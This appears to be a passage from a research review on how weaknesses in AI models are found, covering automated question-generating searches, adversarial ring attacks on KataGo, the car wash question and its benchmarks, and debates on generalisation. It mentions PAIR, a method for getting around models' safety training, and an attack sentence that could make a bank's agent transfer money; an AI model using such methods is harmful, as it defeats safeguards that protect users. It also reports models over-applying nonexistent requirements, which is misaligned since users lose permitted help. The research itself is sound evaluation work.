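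A model may also score poorly on a branch because of a problem with the test. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked well below two much weaker models, Zephyr 7B and Alpaca 13B, on a branch about sensitive communication. Many of the requests in that branch were toxic, and voters tended to prefer the models that complied. GPT-4 lost votes for refusing requests that its developers wanted it to refuse.

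EvalTree needs only the questions and the results, so it also works on models whose internals are secret. But it can't find test gaps, because its tree contains only skills that the benchmark tests. Competency Gaps can find some of them because its dictionary doesn't come from the benchmark.

### Questions that follow a model's mistakes

*AutoDetect* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) goes beyond existing questions by giving language models three roles. An examiner divides a subject, such as Python programming, into topics. A questioner writes five questions on each topic, then writes more based on those that the tested model answered worst. An assessor reads the failures and suggests new topics. GPT-4 writes a reference answer to each question and marks the tested model's response out of ten, with three or less counting as a failure. Llama 2 7B failed 69.0% of the questions and Claude 3 Sonnet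 failed 31.0%.

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, ProbeLLM, that divides its search between new topics and known weak spots. It starts from existing benchmark questions that the model got wrong and grows a tree of new questions from them. To find new topics, it gives the question writer a representative sample of the questions so far and instructs it to find a different topic. To investigate a weak spot, it has the writer change details of a question, such as names.

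The program decides where to add the next question by giving each branch the score

*E*/*N* + β√(ln *M*/*N*),

where *N* is the number of questions it has already added to the branch, *E* is how many of them the model got wrong, and *M* is the number added to the parent branch. The first term favors branches that produce failures, and the second favors branches that the program has rarely tried. The constant β sets the balance between them. Suppose β = 1 and the parent has 100 questions. A branch with 10 failures in 20 questions scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98, and one with a single failure in 4 questions scores 0.25 + 1.07 = 1.32. The program therefore tries the second branch next, despite its lower failure rate.

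ProbeLLM uses only questions with a definite answer. The writer can run Python code and search the web to work out that answer, and GPT-5.2 then compares the tested model's response with it. Afterwards, ProbeLLM groups the failures by both the question and the kind of mistake. For each group, it gives a language model some typical failures, and borderline failures paired with similar questions that the tested model got right. The pairs help the language model describe where the weakness stops.

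Huang and colleagues compared ProbeLLM with AutoDetect and with PAIR, a method designed to get around a model's safety training. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and Llama 3.1 8B answered them.

| Starting benchmark | AutoDetect | PAIR | ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 67% | 46% | 86% |
| SuperGLUE (understanding language) | 38% | 44% | 71% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 46% | 38% | 90% |
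| HellaSwag (how a situation continues) | 45% | 35% | 75% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56% | 40% | 78% |

The table gives the share of generated questions that Llama got wrong. This measures how efficiently each method produces wrong answers, not how many weaknesses it finds. A program that found one weak spot and asked about it 100 times could get close to 100%. The number of failure types is more informative. Huang and colleagues report 10 to 19 types for each of four models, compared with 2 to 6 when they grouped the same models' failures on existing benchmarks.

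They also report a noise rate, the share of failures that don't fit into any group. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 37% with ProbeLLM, 61% with AutoDetect and 77% with PAIR. A low rate makes the results easier to use, but a failure that fits no group can still be real.

### Tasks that a model invents

AutoDetect starts from a topic and ProbeLLM from a benchmark, while *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) gives the searching model almost no starting point. The paper calls the searching model the "scientist" and the model under test the "subject".

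The program keeps an archive of tasks that starts with only trivial ones, such as repeating a greeting. At each step, the scientist sees a random sample from the archive and writes a new family of tasks in Python, with instructions and a way to score the answers. It also checks how easily the subject solves the tasks and adjusts their difficulty. If the family is too similar to its nearest neighbors in the archive, the scientist discards it. Otherwise, the subject attempts the tasks several times, and the program records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds or a failure if it consistently fails.

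With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 proposals produced 1,330 new task families, at about 10 cents each. The tasks ranged from Sudoku to interpreting legal texts. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but made mistakes in a sequence of three arithmetic operations. About 20% of proposals still counted as new at the end, so the search had not run out of new tasks.

### Mistakes in the answer key

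When a model writes both the question and the reference answer, an apparent failure may come from a mistake in the question or answer. All three groups had people check a sample. For AutoDetect, annotators judged 87.3% of GPT-4's reference answers correct. For ProbeLLM, the figure was 93.6%, probably because the model writing the answers could run code and search the web. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, people considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and the automatic scoring mostly agreed with human scoring but was slightly too lenient.

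These errors could account for a larger share of the apparent failures as the tested model improves. Suppose 6.4% of ProbeLLM's reference answers are wrong and each one makes a correct response look like a failure. Llama 3.1 8B got about 80% of the questions wrong, so at most 8% of its failures would be false. GPT-5.2 got 29% wrong in a similar test, so up to 22% of its failures could be false. By the same reasoning, wrong reference answers could explain up to 41% of the failures that AutoDetect found in Claude 3 Sonnet.

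The search can make this worse. ProbeLLM adds more questions wherever the model being tested seems to fail, so if the model writing the questions keeps getting a topic wrong, the search will concentrate on that topic. Huang and colleagues also tried other question writers. GPT-5.2 got 32% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's questions wrong and 46% of those from Llama 3.3 70B. Llama is the weaker writer, so its higher figure may be due to wrong reference answers as much as to better questions.

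One of the example failures that Lu and colleagues chose is doubtful. The task was to take a sentence ending in "lazy dog", reverse the order of the words, capitalize each word and then replace "dog" with "cat". GPT-4o's answer began with "Dog". Most people would probably expect "Cat", but a program that followed the instructions literally would have given the same answer as GPT-4o, because the second step had already changed "dog" to "Dog".

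### Weaknesses that both models share

A searching model may also overlook weaknesses it shares with the tested model, especially if the two are the same. Lu and colleagues replaced the searching model, which they call the scientist, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and kept GPT-4o as the subject. Claude generated 2,873 new task families, which covered many of the same topics but included stranger ones, such as biology inspired by quantum physics. In one task, GPT-4o had to make a cipher from color words but used animal names instead. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists. The totals aren't directly comparable across scientists, because each one judged which of its own tasks were new.

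The ProbeLLM results hint at the same effect. GPT-5.2 had only 5 types of failure when it apparently also wrote the questions, but 10 when either Claude 4.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3 70B wrote them. The error rates with the first two writers were similar (29% and 32%), so the number of failures can't explain the difference between them. For DeepSeek V3.2, which wrote none of the questions, those from the same three writers exposed 10, 9 and 12 types. We would expect this pattern if GPT-5.2 tends to miss its own weaknesses, but the comparison covers only two models, and the searches didn't all cover the same benchmarks.

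Using several models doesn't help find a weakness they all share, or one that the test format excludes. These searches used only text, so they could not have found that models misread pictures of clocks.

They also tested single answers rather than work over many steps. Searching for an agent's weaknesses requires an environment with tools and data, like the ones *Agent-World* uses for its diagnostic tasks.

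### A hidden weakness in Go programs

The board game Go avoids some of these problems because its rules determine who won and researchers can train an opponent from scratch. By 2022, the best Go programs were far stronger than any human. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, had learned by playing against itself, using the equivalent of over 15,000 days of computation on one V100 graphics chip.

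Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program purely to beat KataGo. The adversary started from random settings and played against fixed copies of KataGo, first early versions that didn't look ahead, then stronger ones once it was winning often enough. It had access to the moves KataGo's network favored in any position, but not to the network's parameters.

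The first adversary got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. After training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo had used, it won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead. These wins were partly a technicality, so the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early and trained another adversary, which got KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured it. This adversary won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

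The adversary loses to amateurs, but human experts learned its strategy and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs. Ordinary play hadn't revealed the weakness, presumably because neither strong players nor KataGo itself tried to set up such rings.

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the new versions defended well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense by training new adversaries. They also made their own version of KataGo through nine rounds of training an adversary and then training KataGo to beat it.

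| KataGo version | Adversary | Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | First ring adversary | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, with ring positions in training | Retrained ring adversary | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New method without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Retrained ring adversary | 65,536 | 56% |
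| After nine rounds | Last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

All but one of the adversaries in the table used some form of ring. The exception got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then used a rule against repeating positions to stop it from recapturing. The ring variants looked much alike to people and were no harder for them to defend against, but a version of KataGo that had learned to handle one often lost to the next, apparently because it had learned particular shapes instead of the general danger.

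Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer to test whether the original design caused the weakness. The new program reached professional strength but still lost to ring attacks. They suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that trains against an opponent that plays the same way is unlikely to explore unusual positions.

### Rare failures and empty searches

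The ring weakness rarely affected KataGo's ordinary games, but anyone who knew about it could win fairly reliably. So whether a rare failure matters depends on whether somebody might cause it deliberately. A bank should worry about a single sentence that makes its agent transfer money to a stranger, even if no customer would type it by accident.

For accidental failures, developers need to know how often users do the kind of task that causes them. Suppose a search finds that an agent fails 90% of the time on a task that makes up one in a million requests, and 5% of the time on a task that makes up one in ten. In a million requests, the first weakness causes about one failure and the second about 5,000, but the search would rank the first one higher. EvalTree has an advantage when its questions come from real conversations, as in the WildChat collection, because the size of a branch then gives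 a rough idea of how often users make that kind of request.

Failing to find a weakness is only weak evidence that a system has none. In the nine rounds of training against KataGo, three of the adversaries had little success against the version they were trying to beat. The ninth adversary, which trained for longer, beat all three of those versions, so the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck on poor strategies.

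A search that finds nothing suggests that a weakness is hard to find with that method and that amount of effort. Tseng and colleagues use the computation an attacker needs as one of their measures of robustness. By that measure, the nine rounds improved robustness, because the resulting version was harder to beat than the 2022 one when it was allowed to search deeply. Even so, the separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of the computation used to train the version it beat.

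We can also put more trust in a search that finds nothing if the same method has found known weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues made up test results for an imaginary model with ten planted weaknesses and measured how well EvalTree and two other methods recovered them. EvalTree did best in most settings. But the researchers had to think of the ten weaknesses themselves, so the experiment can't show how well EvalTree would find one that nobody had imagined.

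## Weaknesses that came to light in use

People use AI models for things that no test designer or search program has thought of, so they sometimes discover a weakness first. In 2026, a question about a car wash went from a social media post to a controlled experiment in about five months. Anyone who read the models' answers could see what was wrong. Mistakes in professional work are harder to notice, so fewer are likely to become public.

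### The car wash question

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the car wash question to a post on the social network Mastodon on 15 February 2026. The user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. All four chat assistants in the post recommended walking, although the user needed the car there to wash it.

Four days later, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reported how many more models answered the same question. Each had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On the first try, 42 of the 53 said walk. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4), 33 were never right, and the other 15 gave mixed answers. Even ten correct answers are weak evidence of reliability, since a model that fails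 26% of the time has a 5% chance of getting ten in a row right.

The reasons were sometimes worse than the answers. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on the first run, on the grounds that producing the food a walker needs causes pollution. In each of the next ten runs, it made the same argument but recommended walking.

Wunderlich also had 10,000 people answer the question, and 71.5% said drive. He compares this with GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, but the figures aren't equivalent because most people who said drive would presumably say so again, whereas GPT-5 gave different answers to the same question. His company, Opper, sells access to AI models, as well as tools for giving them more context, the remedy his article recommends. Opper therefore benefits if the failure looks serious, but the test is easy to repeat and the full data are public.

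### Why models say walk

Li, Zhang and colleagues studied seven open models to see which part of the question determined the answer. In the six that answered "walk", changing the distance affected the answer 8.7 to 38 times as much as changing the goal. For that comparison, they changed the short distance to 100 kilometres, which is extreme, and the goal from washing the car to buying a coffee. With vaguer replacements, the ratio was only 1.2 to 19. They therefore treat the ratio as a rough indication that distance matters more, not as a measurement.

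In a more informative experiment, they varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculated whether each model was more likely to answer "walk" or "drive". They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. For some of the models, the table gives the shortest distance at which the model was more likely to answer "drive".

| Model | To the car wash | To a coffee shop |
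|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 km | 5 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 km | Never, up to 100 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 m | 500 m |

If a model properly accounted for the need for the car, distance would not affect its answer about whether to walk or drive to the car wash. In the six models that failed, the need for the car only shortened the distance at which they switched to driving. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, but its preference still grew with distance, as it did for trips to get coffee. It probably got the question right because it is less inclined to recommend walking anywhere.

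These figures come from the probabilities of the two words immediately after the question, before the model writes any reasoning. The format matters, because GPT-OSS-120B was right only once in ten attempts in Wunderlich's test.

### Related questions

A model that has overcome this weakness should also get related questions right, such as whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car. It should also recommend walking when the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. A model that always recommends driving would pass the original test but fail the gift card question.

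Li, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called CORE-100 to check both. It has 100 everyday scenarios, each in two versions that differ by a word or two. For example, a couch that is too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. In one version an unstated requirement makes the more cautious option correct, and in the other the requirement is gone and the easy option is correct. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the answer to each version. If *p*<sub>A</sub> is how often a model chooses the cautious option when the requirement applies, and *p*<sub>R</sub> is how often it does so when the requirement is gone, then its selectivity is

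*S* = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>.

A model that always chooses the cautious option has a perfect *p*<sub>A</sub> but a selectivity of 0. GPT-5.4's selectivity was 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, compared with 0.87 for the human raters. The human figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which scenarios to keep.

In sixteen of the scenarios, as in the car wash question, some object has to be at the destination. The table compares results on these scenarios with Wunderlich's results on the original question.

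| Model | Original question, February 2026 | Similar questions, July 2026 | Chose the cautious option without needing to (all 100 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not tested | 96% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5 of 10 | 96% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 10 | 69% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 of 10 | 48% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | Not tested | 47% | 31% |

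All ten models in the experiment applied a nonexistent requirement more often than they missed a real one. A benchmark with only questions like the original would therefore have overstated every model's ability.

The difference between February and July probably doesn't come from developers fixing the weakness. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Li, Zhang and colleagues used dates from September 2025, so its developers can't have trained it on a question that spread in February. Claude Opus 4.6 already answered correctly four days after the original post. Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that training on the question may have raised some newer models' scores, but the scores don't show whether it did. Many models also still got the original question wrong in a later poll. Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car* polled a different set of 35 models, of which 22 wrongly said walk and 12 said drive.

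Success on the original question is also a poor predictor of success on slightly different ones. Claude Opus 4.6 got the original right every time, along with all the similar questions in CORE-100. It scored 80.6% on questions where an object had to be present in an earlier set by the same researchers, which let models answer in their own words. On SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests that can't work as stated, it avoided the trap only 44.5% of the time.

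*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, which was built by generating requests and keeping those that a strong model failed. In one request, the user wants to carry water in a slotted spoon. In another, the user wants to fill up an electric car at a petrol station. The requests also contain numbers that invite calculation. The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided 54.8% of the traps, and GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5%. Because the requests were selected this way, these figures don't measure how often models make such mistakes in everyday use.

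The models mostly seem to know the relevant facts. When Wu and colleagues asked about the obstacle without the surrounding task, models could often explain what was wrong. In 44% of its answers, GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but still went along with the request. The failures therefore come largely from using knowledge unreliably, and more factual training may not help much.

### Repairs by prompting

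If a model already has the knowledge, a better prompt might be enough. Jo (2026) tested this in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* ten days after the original post, running each of six prompts 20 times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered correctly when given the question alone. Telling it to set out the situation, task, action and result raised its success rate to 85%. Giving it details about the user instead, including where the car was parked, raised the rate to only 30%. With everything combined in one prompt, the rate was 100%.

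The improvement was fragile, and testing the instructions alone would not have revealed this. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 attempts when its prompt contained only the instructions about situation, task, action and result. When the same instructions were inside longer prompts like those companies use in products, it was right in none of 20 attempts with one prompt and six of 20 with another.

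Both studies used a single question to which the answer was always "drive", so they couldn't distinguish better reasoning from a general tendency to recommend driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues could make that distinction because they had pairs. They tried three prompts on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, by 0.04. Another prompt, which instructed the model to imagine that the main resource or place was unavailable, made DeepSeek R1 apply absent requirements 31 percentage points more often and barely changed how often it noticed real ones. Wu and colleagues report that simple prompts greatly reduce failures on SaliTrap. But every SaliTrap request contains a trap, so a prompt that made a model treat every request as a trap would also raise its score.

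A grader can have the same bias. When Li, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.4 the hidden requirement in each scenario before it graded answers, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in the versions where the requirement no longer applied. Without that information, its grades were all correct. A test category based on a public failure, like the ones Google researchers made for Humanity's First Exam, therefore also needs similar cases in which the usual answer is right.

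### Mistakes that experts miss

A wrong business recommendation can be harder to spot than the mistake in advising someone to walk to the car wash. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, first released in 2023), the study that gave jaggedness its name, examined this problem with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. It randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

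On a set of 18 realistic tasks that GPT-4 could handle, consultants with AI completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated more highly. A separate task required consultants to combine figures from a spreadsheet with notes from interviews to advise a company. About 84% of those without AI reached the right conclusion, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to do so.

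The researchers chose this task because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong, so the result doesn't show how often consultants meet such tasks. But many professionals failed to catch a wrong answer in their own field. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, where several of the researchers work, concludes that polished output doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

GPT-4 is long out of date, so the 19 points are not an estimate for current agents. But combining information from several sources is still hard for much stronger models. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduced a benchmark that measures this. Professionals from firms such as Google and McKinsey developed four projects that each represent several weeks of work, including one in banking operations and one in product management. In the 91 tasks, an agent has to produce things like financial models and board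 presentations by searching through emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files that sometimes contradict each other.

When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%. That standard of meeting every criterion is demanding. An agent with a 70% chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria would meet all ten on only about 3% of tasks (0.7<sup>10</sup>). Much of the work that missed some criteria might still be useful to somebody who checked it. The strongest group of models passed about 55% of the checks that required only the prompt, but only about 40% of those that required five or more files.

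Weaker and stronger models also failed in different ways. Weaker models often missed the relevant files, or produced unusable work or none. Stronger ones more often left out a requirement, sometimes one that appeared only in the source files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes the stronger models as failing more quietly. A manager would notice a missing presentation immediately, but might approve one that ignored a restriction mentioned in a single email.

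These results are shares of each group's failures, so they don't show that stronger models make more of these mistakes. Suppose a weak model fails 80 times, 20 of them because it missed a requirement, and a strong model fails 30 times, 15 of them for that reason. The share rises from 25% to 50%, while the number falls from 20 to 15. Users of the strong model would encounter fewer hidden mistakes, but they would fail to notice a larger share of its failures.

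Newer models have done better. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model was 146 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 on the benchmark's Elo scale in July, mainly because it met more criteria and its analysis was better. By December, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* with 1,811 points, 158 more than Claude Opus 5. But Elo ratings only compare models with each other, so they don't show how many tasks the best model now completes without a mistake.

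AA-AnalystAgent, another test from the same firm, does give absolute figures. It has 80 data analysis tasks, each attempted five times. Artificial Analysis uses pass^5, the share of tasks solved in all five attempts, as the main score. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest, at 62.5%. Artificial Analysis reports that no model succeeded in more than 71.3% of its attempts, so GPT-6.2 Astra must have failed at least 28.7% of its attempts. All those failures were on the 37.5% of tasks that it didn't solve every time, so it failed at least three-quarters of its attempts at them. Its weaknesses are therefore concentrated in particular tasks. Inkling 2 Mini, a much less capable model overall, solved 91.3% of tasks at least once but succeeded in only 71.0% of its attempts. Most of its failures were on tasks that it sometimes solved.

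### Public reports, incidents and logs

Public complaints are a poor guide to how common a failure is, because people have to notice it and choose to report it. Suppose a million people ask an agent for travel advice and 1% get absurd answers. If 90% of those affected notice, and one in 1,000 of those who notice posts about it, there will be 10,000 failures and nine posts. Suppose another million ask for a contract summary, and 5% of the summaries omit an important clause. If only 2% of those affected notice, and they post at the same rate, there will be 50,000 failures and one post. The omissions would be more common and probably more harmful, but they would attract far less attention.

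The number of posts about a failure can also reflect how entertaining it is. Once the car wash question had spread, many people presumably asked it just to see what their assistant would say.

Incident reports, which are accounts by a company or an investigator of something that went wrong, usually contain more detail. They can include which tools the agent had, what it did and which safeguards failed, so a developer can often build a test from one. But they mostly cover failures that caused visible harm, and they rarely mention how many similar tasks went well, so ten reported incidents could come from a thousand tasks or a billion. Tests can also produce incidents. In 2026, some agents under test acted in ways that the tests had not been built to observe.

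Deployment logs, the records a company keeps of what users asked and what its agents did, are a better basis for estimating failure rates because they include the successes, but they don't include correct answers to check the agents' work against. A company can look for signs of trouble, such as a user repeating a request or undoing an agent's changes, but those signs appear only when the user notices a problem. To find the failures users missed, the company would have to draw tasks at random and have experts check the work against the original sources. If the experts found 12 failures in 300 tasks, the company could estimate a failure rate of 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 7%.

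Checking the agent's work is expensive when each task takes hours to review, especially since the company would need extra tasks from unusual fields like maritime insurance. The most useful records may also contain medical details or trade secrets, so outside researchers can seldom see them. If lawyers stopped using the agent for contracts after a few bad summaries, its measured failure rate would fall even though it had not improved.

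## Whether weak areas rise with strong ones: comparisons across models and over time

Developers would have less need to find every weak area if progress elsewhere improved those areas too. Newer models do better than older ones at nearly everything researchers measure, from olympiad mathematics to reading clocks. Skills carrying over between domains could explain this, but so could companies training their models on more kinds of task each year, even if no skill carried over.

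### What people in the field expect

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, expects broad training to produce general ability. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (February 2026), he compares today's reinforcement learning with the early days of pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of stories, and getting better at predicting stories did little to improve its predictions of other text. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and began to do things it had never practised, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices roughly as a simple statistical model would.

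Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is changing in the same way, as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He says Anthropic builds training environments to get models to generalise, not to cover each skill. He is also confident that this generalisation extends to tasks whose results are hard to check: "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't." He cites no experiment when Patel presses him, and he has a commercial interest in the answer. He concedes that models might master everything that can be checked and only part of the rest.

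Patel asks why companies spend so much on teaching agents to use particular programs, such as Slack, if agents will soon be able to learn on the job. Amodei answers that the variety of skills matters more than any individual one. He may be right, but his view is hard to test, because training on a huge variety of tasks also leaves fewer tasks that a model has never practised.

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks progress on a task depends mostly on whether a program can check the result. If no program can check it, he writes, improvement has to come from imitation or from "neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed". He therefore expects mathematics and code to improve faster than creative work, strategy and common sense.

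In a talk in April 2026 he added that some strengths are accidents of what developers put into the training data. *Jagged Intelligence*, a set of notes on the talk, gives his example of chess. GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, and he attributed the improvement largely to somebody at OpenAI adding a lot of chess data. This is a second-hand account of an anecdote, but outsiders could easily mistake such a gain for a benefit of a larger model.

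Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company SSI, is more pessimistic about generalisation. He says in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. Most people would expect a student who does well after only 100 hours to have a better career. He also suspects that companies design training tasks with benchmarks in mind because they want good scores on release day. If so, benchmark results would improve faster than the abilities they are meant to measure.

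Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025), gives reasons for lasting unevenness that have less to do with training. One of her colleagues at Georgetown University manages a research centre's finances, which involves using several awkward websites, working from partly outdated guidance, and knowing whom to ask for an exception. Better reasoning won't give a model that information. She also mentions work where someone is trying to trick the agent, and work that requires physical presence.

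Toner's clearest example of the opposite view is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner that labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. A single trend line can't represent a model that answers doctoral-level science questions but can't count how often two lines cross. Toner thinks AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, and she isn't predicting slow progress, but she thinks the order in which abilities arrive will matter a great deal in the meantime.

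Amodei and Karpathy agree that models improve fastest on tasks where programs can check the results, but disagree about how much of that improvement carries over to other tasks. A rising average over many benchmarks can't show who is right, because it includes the tasks that developers trained the models for.

### One factor behind many scores

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. We would expect a larger difference if coding, mathematics and general knowledge were separate abilities.

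Researchers often summarise such data with principal component analysis. If *x*<sub>ij</sub> is model *i*'s score on benchmark *j*, the method looks for weights *w*<sub>j</sub>, whose squares add up to 1, that make the combined score

*c*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>j</sub>*x*<sub>ij</sub>

vary as much as possible between models. The variance of *c*, divided by the total variance of all the benchmarks, is the share that this first component explains. The second component is the combination that explains most of what is left.

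In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half the variance in benchmark scores. Its largest weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. A model with a high value on this component tends to do well across benchmarks, so Epoch AI calls it general capability.

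The second component separates models that are good at using computers and acting as agents from those that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks this reflects Anthropic's focus on coding agents. The component is only borderline statistically significant, and the models are from 2024 and 2025, so it is weak evidence that companies can improve one set of abilities without improving the others.

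A large first component adds little to the fact that the scores are correlated. Suppose every pair of *k* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, and all the scores are on a standard scale. The first component then explains a share of

[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]/*k*.

With ten benchmarks and a correlation of 0.68, that share is 71%, whatever the reason for the correlation. Epoch AI found a lower share, about half, presumably because the two analyses used different benchmarks and handled missing scores differently. For the component analysis, Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar results, which may have made the data look more orderly.

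Specialised ability doesn't explain all of the other half of the variance. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography* that leaderboard scores also contain a lot of measurement noise, and they use data on more than 4,000 models to separate its sources.

Researchers disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023, one by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one by Ilic that found one. It argues that factor analysis needs a set of tests covering nearly all the relevant abilities, which took psychologists decades to assemble for people. Without such a set, adding a new kind of test can be enough to produce a new factor, and a weakness that no benchmark tests can't affect the factors.

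### Why correlated scores are weak evidence of transfer

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities a person has. His study treats 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 as if they were people taking a set of tests, using 14 benchmarks. But unlike people in a typical psychology sample, successive models from one company often inherit training from earlier ones, and the later models also get more data and computing power.

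This matters because two abilities that improve over the same years will be correlated even if they have nothing to do with each other. As Epoch AI acknowledges, models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose a company trains separately for law and mathematics, and both scores follow the same upward trend, with independent variation around it. Their correlation is then

*r* = σ<sub>trend</sub><sup>2</sup>/(σ<sub>trend</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>other</sub><sup>2</sup>),

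where σ<sub>trend</sub> is the standard deviation due to the trend and σ<sub>other</sub> is the standard deviation of everything else. If these are 20 and 10 points, the correlation is 400/500, or 0.8. No training in either subject has helped with the other.

Comparing only models released at about the same time would remove most of the trend. It would still leave differences between developers, since a large company can afford more training data in both law and mathematics than a small one.

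Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the scores. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it helps everywhere. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent explanation, partly because of the Claude component but more because companies are buying so many specialised training tasks. But it notes that companies might buy these tasks even if each one improved performance in many other areas.

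A correlation between scores in two areas also doesn't show that the gap between them is closing. If three successive models score 70%, 80% and 90% on mathematics, and 10%, 20% and 30% on clocks, the correlation is perfect but the gap stays at 60 points. To see whether models are becoming more even, researchers have to compare the sizes of the gaps, as the jaggedness index does.

### Predicting results from what a task demands

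Factor analysis derives its factors from models' scores, so the factors can change when researchers add another model. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Zhou and colleagues, instead introduces 18 rubrics for rating what a task demands, and uses the ratings to predict whether a model will succeed at a particular task it hasn't attempted.

*Scales++* (2025) uses these ratings to choose small subsets of large benchmarks. GPT-4o rates each task from 0 to 5 on each scale, according to how much the ability in question contributes to success. The scales include logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, understanding other minds, knowledge of several fields, and recognising what one does and doesn't know.

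Suppose a question about a medicine's dose is rated 2 for quantitative reasoning and 4 for applied science. A model that can usually handle level 4 in quantitative reasoning but only level 2 in applied science will probably fail, even if its average score is excellent. Another model with the same average and the opposite strengths might well succeed. A single capability score would give both models the same chance of success.

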